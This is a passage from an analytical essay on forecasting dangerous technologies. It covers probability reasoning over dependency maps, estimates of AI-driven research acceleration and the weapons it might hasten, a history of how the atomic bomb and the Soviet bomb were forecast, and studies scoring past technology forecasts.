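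The paper describes its map as far from definitive and as one of many possible maps. The interviews are the stronger half of the trial, but the list they produced also has a problem. The experts named limitations of current methods with human-level performance in mind, and overcoming such limitations is not always a prerequisite. The list includes conscious perception and humans' ability to interpret a network's internal workings, and it is far from obvious that a machine must have either one to do useful work. Polhem's comparison of flying machines with birds carried the same danger, since aeroplanes fly without feathers or sinews. AI systems have since reached several of the milestones, including reading comprehension, so anyone can now compare parts of the map with events.

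Counting arrows is also an unreliable way to find canaries. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that a poorly understood milestone probably contains several smaller ones. Splitting that milestone gives more arrows to the steps it depends on, so a step can become a canary merely because someone described its successors in more detail.

They also warn that machine learning researchers may overrate the areas they work on, while people from other fields may not know what current systems can do. A large and varied group may find more of the relevant milestones but is less likely to agree on one map. They add that a canary is useful only if some time passes between its arrival and the steps that follow, and that a good map could speed up progress towards the endpoint by showing which problems are worth solving. That is a moderate worry for AI, since thousands of researchers already discuss their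 priorities openly. It is much more serious for a weapon, because a reliable map of the missing steps is close to a plan for building it.

Cremer and Whittlestone reply that the realistic alternative is individual scholars' guesses, which they expect to be wrong more often than a structured group's. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence for it, and they accept that only trials could show how accurate the method is.

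### From arrows to probabilities

An arrow that means "progress here makes progress there more likely" is too vague to calculate a probability from, because it doesn't show whether the endpoint requires all the steps that point to it or only one of them. If steps A and B are independent and have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the chance of getting both is 0.35, but the chance of at least one is 0.85. The forecaster therefore has to mark which steps a route needs together and which are alternatives.

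Suppose a route to some weapon requires technologies A and B, and then someone has to integrate them. A forecaster gives A a 0.7 chance of arriving by 2040 and B a 0.5 chance. If both arrive by then, the forecaster gives a 0.4 chance that someone has also integrated them by 2040. If A and B are independent, the chance that the route is complete by 2040 is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14.

Now suppose that B can't arrive without A. The probability of getting both is then just the probability of getting B, which is 0.5, so the route has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If A and B instead compete for the same money and people, B may tend to arrive when A doesn't. The probability of getting both could then be as low as 0.2, which would give the route a probability of 0.08. The same three estimates are therefore compatible with any probability from 0.08 to 0.20, depending on how A and B are related.

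A second, independent route with a probability of 0.10 raises the total. Both routes stay closed with probability 0.86 × 0.90 = 0.774, so at least one is open with probability of about 0.23. New evidence then changes the total by different amounts:

| Assumption | First route | At least one route |
|---|---|---|
| A and B independent | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| B never arrives without A | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| A and B independent, and A has arrived | 0.20 | 0.28 |
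| A and B independent, and B has arrived | 0.28 | 0.35 |

If A arrives, the total rises only from 0.23 to 0.28, because A was already likely. If B arrives, the total rises to 0.35, even though B has no more outgoing arrows than A. Forecasters choosing which steps to watch should therefore consider how unlikely each step is as well as how much depends on it.

The 0.4 probability of integration depends on when B arrives. If B arrives in 2030, engineers have ten years to combine it with A, but if it arrives in 2039 they have one. A forecaster who imagines only the early arrival will set the probability too high. It is safer to give each step a range of dates and have a computer simulate many possible histories.

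The more steps a map has, the more the forecast depends on whether they are prerequisites or alternatives. For example, five independent steps might each have a 50 percent chance of arriving by a certain date. If all five are prerequisites for one route, the probability that the route is open by then is 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. If each step is a complete route on its own, the probability that at least one route is open is about 97 percent.

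The same effect distorts dates. If five independent prerequisites each have a median arrival date of 2040, the last of them will probably arrive later, perhaps much later, because an even chance of having all five requires about an 87 percent chance of having each one. If any one of five independent routes would be enough, there is an even chance of success once each route has about a 13 percent chance.

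Independence is a strong assumption, because many steps speed up or slow down together. Suppose research in the coming years is equally likely to go well or badly. If it goes well, each of the five steps has an 80 percent chance, and if it goes badly, each has a 20 percent chance. Each step still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance of getting all five rises from 3 percent under independence to 16 percent, and the chance of getting at least one falls from 97 to 84 percent. A common cause therefore makes a route that needs many steps more likely to succeed, and makes it less likely that at least one of several alternative routes will.

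### Do long lists of steps make estimates too low?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, thinks that multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to produce forecasts that are far too low, an error he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". He objects to the numbers people put into the calculation, not to the multiplication itself. For example, people are reluctant to call any step nearly certain. If ten steps each have a true probability of 0.99, the chance that all succeed is about 90 percent, but a cautious forecaster who gives each step 0.9 gets about 35 percent.

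People also forget to update as they go down the list. Each probability should assume that all the earlier steps have succeeded, which is often evidence that the next one is easier than it looked. In the example of good and bad research years, someone who had seen four steps succeed should give the fifth about 80 percent, but a forecaster who forgets to update enters 50 percent for all five. Forecasters who multiply the probabilities along a single route may also forget that there are other routes.

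In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at about 2 percent, which is what six successive hurdles at 50 percent each would give. Trump won the nomination the next year, but that alone proves little, because 2 percent events sometimes happen. The better criticism is that clearing four hurdles would have shown Trump to be stronger than he looked in August 2015, so his chance of clearing the fifth would have been above 50 percent.

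The opposite error, judging a detailed story too likely, is at least as well documented. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. A second group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although both events together could not be more likely than the break alone. The added detail made the story easier to imagine.

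In experiments by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, people also overrated long chains of likely events. They preferred betting on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red to betting on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red, even though the chance of seven in a row is only 48 percent. This is a good reason to write out the steps of a vivid scenario, because the list shows how many things have to happen.

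These findings are compatible with Yudkowsky's charge. People tend to overestimate the probability of a story when they judge it as a whole, but they can underestimate it when they split it into many parts and multiply their probabilities. A forecaster can therefore make the estimate both ways and investigate any large gap. Merging some steps and repeating the calculation also helps. If three broad steps give 20 percent and twelve narrower steps along the same route give 2 percent, at least one set of numbers must be wrong. For each step, the forecaster should picture a world in which the earlier steps have succeeded and ask what people there would know.

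Neither check finds routes that nobody has listed, and people are bad at allowing for these. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with several of the main branches removed. The participants should have moved the missing probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. People who read a dependency map probably also underestimate the routes it leaves out.

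A forecaster can correct for this by adding a separate line for unlisted routes. In the earlier example, a 0.10 chance that some unlisted, independent route opens by 2040 would raise the total from 0.23 to 0.30. But maps can omit prerequisites as well as routes. If each of the two listed routes also has an independent 20 percent chance of failing because of a requirement nobody noticed, the total falls to 0.26. The sizes of both allowances are guesses, but setting them to zero is also a guess, and a bad one for anyone who has to prepare for the worst. Forecasters can base their guesses on old maps by checking how often a technology arrived by a route that was missing from them.

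### From research effort to dates

A forecast can estimate how much work remains on a technology instead of giving the probability that it arrives by a fixed date. Researchers often find it easier to say how much work remains than when they will finish it. Suppose a technology needs 20 more years of work at today's level of effort. If effort grows by 5 percent a year and each unit of effort stays equally productive, the work takes about 14 years. It takes longer than that if later discoveries are harder to make or if more researchers get in one another's way.

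AI could shorten the work much more, but only the parts it can speed up. Suppose 20 years of work remain and AI makes the first three quarters ten times faster, so that they take 1.5 years instead of 15. If the last quarter has to follow at its old pace, it still takes 5 years. The total is then 6.5 years, which is only about three times faster overall.

Making the AI even faster hardly helps. At a hundred times the old speed, the total is 5.15 years, and no speed brings it below 5. Extending AI to more kinds of work would help more. If the tenfold speed-up covered 90 percent of the work instead of 75, the total would fall to 3.8 years. The share of work that AI cannot speed up therefore matters more than how much AI speeds up the rest, and it is usually harder to estimate.

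### A century in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI will more likely than not bring a century's worth of technological progress in ten years or less, unless people agree to slow it down. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. They estimated in early 2025 that AI's total capacity for research was growing at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power needed to run a model of given ability was falling by a factor of ten each year and the computing power available for running models was growing 2.5-fold. This makes little difference while AI does only a small part of the research, but once AI does as much as all human researchers together, its growth will account for most of the growth in total research effort.

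They estimate that making a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold in that time. Progress ten times as fast takes far more than ten times the effort because easy discoveries run out and parallel researchers duplicate one another's work. In their conservative scenario, AI's research effort matches human effort and then grows fivefold a year for a decade, reaching about ten million times its starting level.

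MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that research also requires experiments, equipment and waiting. But they argue that a century's worth of progress is a total across all fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow ones in medicine. AI could also choose experiments more carefully, reuse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which in some ways would have taken millions of researcher-years by experiment. To be cautious, they assume that physical obstacles multiply the required increase in effort by ten, from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. The increase in their conservative scenario is still well above 10,000-fold.

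This allowance is the weakest part of the argument. It assumes that researchers can always make up for a shortage of experiments by putting ten times the effort into thinking. In the 20-year example, no amount of thinking shortens the five years that AI cannot speed up. Real research is somewhere between these cases. AlphaFold shows that calculation can sometimes replace much laboratory work, but the tenfold allowance is a guess about how often it can.

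Total progress across fields is a reasonable guide to how much the world will change, but it does not help to forecast a particular technology. To do that, the forecaster has to look at the steps on the routes to it. For example, a century's worth of mathematical progress in a decade will not produce a pathogen if the missing steps are laboratory work.

### What slows research down now?

Recent studies by AI companies suggest that the physical steps are already holding research back. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists. They reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they spent on more research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to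 later stages such as physical experiments and data collection.

Checking AI's output also uses up some of the time it saves. Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. If a quarter of the 13.5 years saved in the earlier example went to checking, the total would be nearly 10 years instead of 6.5. The time needed for checking varies a lot by field. As Hall explains, formal rules can settle whether a mathematical proof is correct, but to confirm a prediction of what a protein does, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

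The survey may overrepresent frequent users of AI because its organisers recruited scientists through online panels, and people sometimes misjudge how much time they save. A growing backlog shows only that ideas are arriving faster than laboratories test them, and laboratories may still be testing more ideas than ever.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to estimate how far the acceleration could go. Its report *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses about 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), the report's economic model implies that AI's current abilities could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. If AI automated every stage that isn't physical, output in those fields could rise at most 15- or 16-fold. Anthropic's report presents these figures as scenarios that depend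 on its assumptions, not as forecasts.

The upper figure is above the tenfold speed-up needed for a century of progress in a decade, but it applies to two fields with little physical work. In the simple arithmetic of the 20-year example, a ceiling of 16 would mean that AI could not speed up about 6 percent of the work. That share is much larger in some other sciences, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work limits the estimated gains in biology and chemistry. Data gathering takes up nearly 29 percent of research time but accounts for only about 12 percent of researchers' Claude sessions.

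OpenAI's researchers make a similar point. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing make up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. They warn that gains in some tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. But 98 percent of the scientists who answered their survey still expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on discussions with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validation a new bottleneck in science. All these companies benefit when people believe AI will transform research, so their reports of obstacles are more credible than their optimism.

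This evidence counts against a uniform acceleration, but it doesn't refute MacAskill and Moorhouse. They expect fields that need slow experiments to speed up less, and their argument concerns more capable AI than scientists use today. If experiments became the main obstacle, companies would have a strong incentive to move people into laboratories and build robots to work there. The biomedical data scientist James Zou, whom Hall interviewed, says that today's automated laboratories can handle only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. How quickly that changes is probably the most important unknown in forecasting when advances in biology will arrive. Current laboratory practice gives little support for the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biological and medical research into 5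 to 10 (reported in MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?*, 2026).

### AI and other dangerous technologies

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster progress to bring new or larger weapons, and name four in particular:

- engineered pathogens, as gene synthesis becomes cheaper and requires less expertise
- swarms of tiny armed drones, one for every person on Earth, that would fit in a large aircraft hangar
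- nuclear arsenals far bigger than today's
- atomically precise manufacturing, their name for molecular nanotechnology, which might produce the other weapons as well as mirror bacteria

Applying a single acceleration factor to all three technologies would be misleading because their remaining steps are so different. Bigger nuclear arsenals require no discovery, since several states already know how to build warheads. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories and more robots, to make these larger arsenals possible. Drone swarms require engineering and mass production, and much of the engineering is software. A new pathogen requires laboratory work. If AI continues to help most with software and least with experiments, it will probably bring drone swarms forward by more than it does new pathogens.

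AI can also make a technology more dangerous by allowing more people to follow the route to it, even if the route gets no shorter. If each of ten groups has an independent 1 percent chance of making and releasing a weapon, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent. With a hundred such groups, it is 63 percent. This is Sandberg's point about the number of independent actors, and it applies best to technologies that need little equipment.

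Forecasts for different weapons are also not independent if they all rely on the same assumption about AI. On a dependency map, AI that can do research has arrows to nearly everything. If it arrives early, weapons based on nanotechnology, pathogens and drones may all arrive sooner, and governments would have to deal with them at the same time. Defences would advance faster too. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention stockpiles of protective equipment, germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors, and systems for detecting new pathogens, but they still expect the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to be significantly higher for many years.

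Two forecasts, one in which AI takes over most research and one in which it doesn't, are therefore better than a single average. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions of this kind, along with concrete triggers for reconsidering a plan, such as AI systems having substantially automated more than half of AI research.

The public may not learn when that happens. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, outsiders could miss the most important warning sign on the map. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, although researchers at universities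 were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the proportions may not represent the field.

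## Were nuclear weapons foreseen from the steps that led to them?

Scientists talked about atomic explosives for more than forty years before anyone built one, but until the end of 1938 they knew of no process that could set one off. The first bomb came about six and a half years after they found such a process. How well they foresaw the bomb therefore depends on which year we ask about.

### Energy without a trigger

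Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, and physicists soon realised that radioactive decay releases far more energy than any chemical reaction. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy described the earth as "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a suitable detonator. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects many such remarks from the following decades.

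Soddy also saw that radioactive decay lacked a way to spread from atom to atom. In a chemical explosive, each part that goes off ignites the next, but the break-up of one radioactive atom does not cause another. In April 1914 Ernest Rutherford, the leading physicist in the field, told the US National Academy of Sciences that every attempt to change the rate of decay had failed. H. G. Wells had recently described a war fought with atomic bombs in his novel *The World Set Free*, and Rutherford said the idea did not seem at all promising at present. Wells's bombs were also quite unlike real ones, since each was small but burned indefinitely, leaving old battlefields uninhabitable.

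A careful forecaster in 1914 could have concluded that atoms contained enough energy for a terrible weapon, but that nobody knew how to release it quickly. The forecaster would have had no basis for predicting when such a weapon would be built. The discovery of this energy also inspired forecasts that failed. In 1900 an American chemist wondered whether discs of radium would soon light bicycles, and the press later claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world.

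Some scientists worried about igniting the whole planet. Rutherford reassured a friend that the Earth was so old that this would already have happened if it were possible. This was a good argument about ordinary rock and water, but it did not cover materials that people might purify or arrange in ways that nature doesn't.

### Szilard's missing reaction

Two discoveries at Cambridge in 1932 brought the problem closer to a solution. James Chadwick identified the neutron, which has no electric charge and can therefore enter an atom's nucleus without being repelled. John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released a lot of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that their machine used far more energy than it produced.

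In September 1933 Rutherford called hopes of atomic power "moonshine", but he limited the claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a cable printed in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, dropped this qualification and reported that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. Rutherford was right about proton beams, and his actual words did not rule out a new discovery.

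Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to London, read a report of the speech and was irritated. He soon thought of a way around the problem. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could trigger two more reactions, then four, and so on. After 67 doublings, one reaction would become more than 10^20. But if each reaction triggers only 0.9 others on average, a single starting neutron causes about ten reactions in total and the process dies out. The idea therefore depended on whether any element released enough neutrons.

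According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), by July 1934 Szilard's patent application covered explosives and the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can keep a chain reaction going. In a smaller piece, too many neutrons escape through the surface. In 1936 he persuaded the British Admiralty to take the patent and keep it secret, and told them that it could contribute to bombs many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

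Szilard had the right structure but did not know of any reaction that fitted it, as the historian Alex Wellerstein stresses in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. In effect, Szilard wrote in the patent that such a reaction, if it existed, could release a great deal of energy. He was imagining something closer to artificial radioactivity than to fission, the splitting of a nucleus into large pieces. He also relied on clusters of neutrons that are not in fact stable.

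Szilard's first candidate was beryllium. Edward Teller, a physicist who knew him, explains in a recording for Web of Stories that inaccurate atomic weights made beryllium's last neutron look barely attached. The experiments failed, and Szilard moved on to other elements. Physics Today (1976) reports that he had not quite reached uranium when he heard about fission. By then he had given up. After disappointing work on indium, he wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin that month, and in January Szilard sent a telegram cancelling his letter.

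Wellerstein calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary" and thinks there was no good reason in 1934 to believe that his idea would work. But he also says that Szilard's plan to fire neutrons at many materials wasn't terrible. These judgements are compatible. A forecaster who knew about the patent should have thought a bomb by 1945 unlikely, but a modest search was still justified, because there were only 92 known or expected elements to test and the possible weapon was so important.

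The missing step, nuclear fission, had already happened in a laboratory. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's team bombarded uranium with neutrons and split some of its nuclei, but thought they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei might have broken into large pieces. She offered no proof, and few people took notice. Physicists expected a neutron to dislodge only a particle or two, so her idea was a big departure. By the end of 1934, Szilard had the idea of the chain reaction and Noddack had the idea of fission, but nobody had put them together, and Szilard's secrecy can only have made it less likely that anyone would.

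### From fission to the first bomb

Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained Hahn's result within weeks, and a chain reaction became easy to think of. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that only two people, Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the previous six years. After the news of fission, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently within about a week.

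Physicists still had to find out whether fission released spare neutrons. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons at Columbia University after an afternoon's work. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published the same finding on 18 March, and in April they published a count of about 3.5 neutrons per fission. The modern figure is about 2.5, but both are well above one. A careful forecaster could now say that a chain reaction was probably possible, but this did not show that a bomb was possible too.

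Able physicists disagreed about how seriously to take the danger. Before the experiments, Fermi had called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, put it at 10 percent. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 percent isn't remote if we may die of it. Fermi thought scientific caution meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst. According to Badash and colleagues, nuclear physicists in 1939 generally assumed that any weapon would be the work of the next generation.

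Niels Bohr had a more specific doubt, about whether anyone could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. He argued that the fission seen with slow neutrons came from this rare form, which makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. It is chemically identical to the common form, uranium-238, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. Bohr said that nobody could make a bomb without turning the United States into "one huge factory".

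Whether he was right depended on how much uranium-235 a bomb required. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate that the critical mass of uranium was 44 tons, or 13 tons with a shell that reflected neutrons back. In early 1940 Frisch, by then a refugee in Birmingham, asked his fellow refugee Rudolf Peierls what would happen with nearly pure uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls (1940) concluded in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that 600 grams would sustain a chain reaction. They pointed out that earlier discussions had overlooked the possibility of using nearly pure uranium-235. Physicists had mostly considered reactions driven by slow neutrons, in which the material would blow itself apart before much of it had reacted.

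Frisch and Peierls also outlined a separation plant that would produce 100 grams a day. The time such a plant would need shows why the critical mass mattered so much:

| Uranium-235 needed | Time at 100 grams a day |
|---|---|
| 1 kilogram (the bomb they suggested) | 10 days |
| 46 kilograms (the modern critical mass) | 15 months |
| 44 tons (if Perrin's figure had applied) | 1,200 years |

Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass was too low by a factor of about 77, but the correct figure would still have made a bomb look practical to a government at war. The physicist Cameron Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, explains that they overestimated how readily uranium-235 undergoes fission. His earlier paper, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), calls the analysis fundamentally sound. That is fair, but they were lucky that their estimate was too low rather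 than too high. If they had overestimated the critical mass by the same factor, their figure would have been about 3.5 tons, which the plant would have needed nearly a century to produce. They might well have concluded that Bohr was right and written no memorandum.

They were also wrong about the method of separation, since the one they chose could not purify uranium far enough by itself. This error turned out not to matter much. Fission, the chain reaction, natural uranium and major political support are bottlenecks on Ord's dependency map of the bomb, but uranium could be separated in several ways, and a second route avoided separating uranium-235 altogether. That route used plutonium, which nobody isolated until early 1941, so a forecaster who listed every known route in 1939 would have missed the one that led to the Nagasaki bomb.

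By mid-1941, Britain's MAUD committee had raised the estimate for a bomb to 10 kilograms. The Hiroshima bomb used five or six times as much, though it would have worked with less. MAUD's cost estimate was much less accurate. It expected a plant that could make ten bombs a year to cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times that.

In late 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, predicted that bomb production would start around the end of 1944 and cost $400 million. The first test was on 16 July 1945, and the programme cost about $2 billion. Wellerstein calls the nearly correct date something of a coincidence, because the engineers did not build the bomb quite as Bush expected. Ord gives some of the credit to good planning, since the government could put more money into whichever part was falling behind. That would explain why Bush's cost estimate was further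 off than his date.

Ord divides the six and a half years from the discovery of fission to the bomb into half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor support and three of major support. The government spent over a hundred times as much in the last period as in the first two together. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people and used about 0.4 percent of national output. Bohr had said that building a bomb would require turning the whole country into a factory, and when he saw the scale of the project he joked that he had been right. A country at peace would probably have taken longer, and one that had made the same commitment in 1940 might have taken less time, so we can infer little from the interval about how long the physics alone required.

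### When would the Soviet Union have a bomb?

After August 1945 nobody could doubt that every step was possible. American intelligence analysts only had to estimate how long another country would take to repeat them. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces their successive answers:

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | 1950–1953 |
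| June 1947 | January 1950 | Not given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | Not given, but probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these estimates. Steury notes that the estimates had become more precise but less accurate. According to Burr (2009), a researcher at the National Security Archive, the analysts gave mid-1953 again on 20 September, three weeks after the test. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the error was only "a few months". It was about ten months measured from the earliest date, but nearly four years from the most probable one. In his memorandum to President Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, Hillenkoetter had called the earliest date only "remotely possible".

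The analysts relied heavily on America's timetable. In June 1947 they thought the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. The Americans took 31 months to go from that reactor to their first test. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit". But the American programme had to discover what would work, and the Soviets could skip much of that because they knew that the bomb worked, had spies inside the project, and could read the long official report on it that the US government published in August 1945.

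Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets one or two years. Without it, the programme would have produced a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951, within the range the analysts gave in 1946 and close to the British forecast of January 1951. So the 1946 estimate may have been reasonable for a country working alone. But spying doesn't explain why later estimates favoured 1953.

The main reason for that was uranium. Pre-war geological surveys had led the analysts to believe that the Soviets had little usable ore. But they also had reports that a factory in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. This was six to ten times as much as the United States produced in a year, and the only plausible use for calcium that pure was making uranium metal. The shipments implied a programme far larger than the known ore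 could support. The analysts trusted the surveys and decided that the programme must be going badly, but Soviet miners were working deposits in the Urals that the surveys had missed.

The analysts had also considered different routes to a Soviet bomb. A State Department note of July 1949 says there was definite proof of a large Soviet effort to make heavy water, one of two materials used to slow neutrons in a reactor. According to the note, the Soviets could not have a bomb before mid-1951 if they relied on heavy water alone. There were not even rumours that they were making suitable graphite, the other material, although the note did not rule this out. The Soviets had a bomb almost two years before the heavy-water date, so they cannot have relied on heavy water alone. The analysts were wrong to treat the lack of evidence as informative, because strict Soviet security would have hidden the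 evidence anyway.

### What the forecast changed

When Szilard heard about fission, his first thought was to keep Germany from learning what it could lead to. In February 1939 he asked Joliot-Curie not to publish anything on extra neutrons released by fission. He persuaded American, British and Danish scientists to withhold such results, but Joliot-Curie refused. By the end of April, German officials had held a secret meeting on fission and started a project.

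Katja Grace's case study of Szilard, summarised in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), concludes that Joliot-Curie's paper caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. The paper probably does explain why they started when they did. But three other groups or individuals had thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another, so Joliot-Curie could hardly have kept the idea secret for long by not publishing.

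Szilard's later attempts at secrecy were more successful. He persuaded Fermi not to publish the finding that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and dismissed it, and they came to depend on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Secrecy may not be why the Germans never corrected their mistake. Ord points out that Soviet physicists published a correct measurement of graphite in a leading American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. Grace thinks Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because Germany was far behind for other reasons. The secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists, who noticed in 1940 that prominent physicists had stopped appearing in the journals and inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb.

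Szilard's most famous act was to draft the letter of August 1939 in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. Roosevelt set up a committee, but neither Grace nor Wellerstein thinks it led to the later rush to build the bomb. The push for that came from Britain, where the Frisch-Peierls memorandum led to the MAUD committee. MAUD's report reached Washington in 1941, but the chairman of the American committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from Birmingham, flew over to find out what had happened and convinced influential Americans that a bomb was practical. Einstein's letter had warned that a bomb might be possible, and the British report added estimates of how much material it would need and what it would cost. Both estimates were badly wrong, but they made the bomb a specific project that a government could decide to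 fund.

Fear of a German bomb drove much of this. The fear was reasonable in 1940, because Germany had started early and had excellent physicists. But according to a timeline in *Are you really in a race?*, Hitler decided against an atomic programme in June 1942, before the main American effort had begun. The Americans and British did surprisingly little spying on the German programme until late in the war. They had foreseen the technology correctly but misjudged their rival, and their response led to the weapon being built sooner. In July 1945, Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering detailed terms of surrender.

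### How much does one success prove?

MIRI credits Szilard with several successful predictions, including that a chain reaction was possible and that it could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. These predictions are impressive, but Szilard is famous because he turned out to be right. Suppose 50 scientists each have a speculative idea for a terrible weapon, and each idea has an independent 2 percent chance of working. There is then about a 64 percent chance that at least one idea works and the scientist behind it appears to have had unusual foresight. We would learn very little from that scientist's success about how seriously to take the next such idea.

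The prediction also looks more accurate in hindsight than it was. As Wellerstein told Grace, the patent looks visionary only if we ignore the parts that were wrong. A reader in 1934 would not have known which parts to ignore.

It is not clear that Szilard's early start helped. After five years of thinking about chain reactions, he understood what fission implied as soon as he heard about it, but Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer understood it almost as quickly without that preparation. In 1939 he stood out for his willingness to act on the possibility before anyone had confirmed it.

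The bomb was also unusually easy to forecast once physicists had discovered fission. Most of the remaining questions were about quantities they could measure or calculate, and a world war gave governments a reason to pay for the answers. Few other technologies have had both advantages. To learn how often stepping-stone reasoning succeeds, we would need to collect forecasts before their outcomes were known and count the failures too.

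## How have other long-range forecasts compared with what happened?

Several researchers have scored whole collections of old technology forecasts and found success rates from less than half to about three quarters. Much of that spread probably comes from which forecasts they chose and how strictly they scored them, so the rates are hard to use as a guide until we know what each one measures.

### What the scoring studies found

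*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. This was a generous test, because it counted partial progress and even the latest predictions had had 36 years. General technical expertise helped only weakly, if at all, and expertise in the relevant field made no difference. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Catastrophes are effects, so this is discouraging for anyone forecasting them, though it may matter less for weapons, because people build them for their main effect.

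The best-known collection dates from 1967, when Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they called very likely by 2000. Eight experts later scored the list for Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that they rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent passed. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

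The pass mark was so strict that one judge could make a forecast fail. If seven judges rated a forecast 2 and the eighth rated it 3, for "not yet", the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. Vague forecasts were especially likely to fail this way, because the judges disagreed most about them. For example, one of Kahn and Wiener's items, "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", could be judged true or false of almost any decade.

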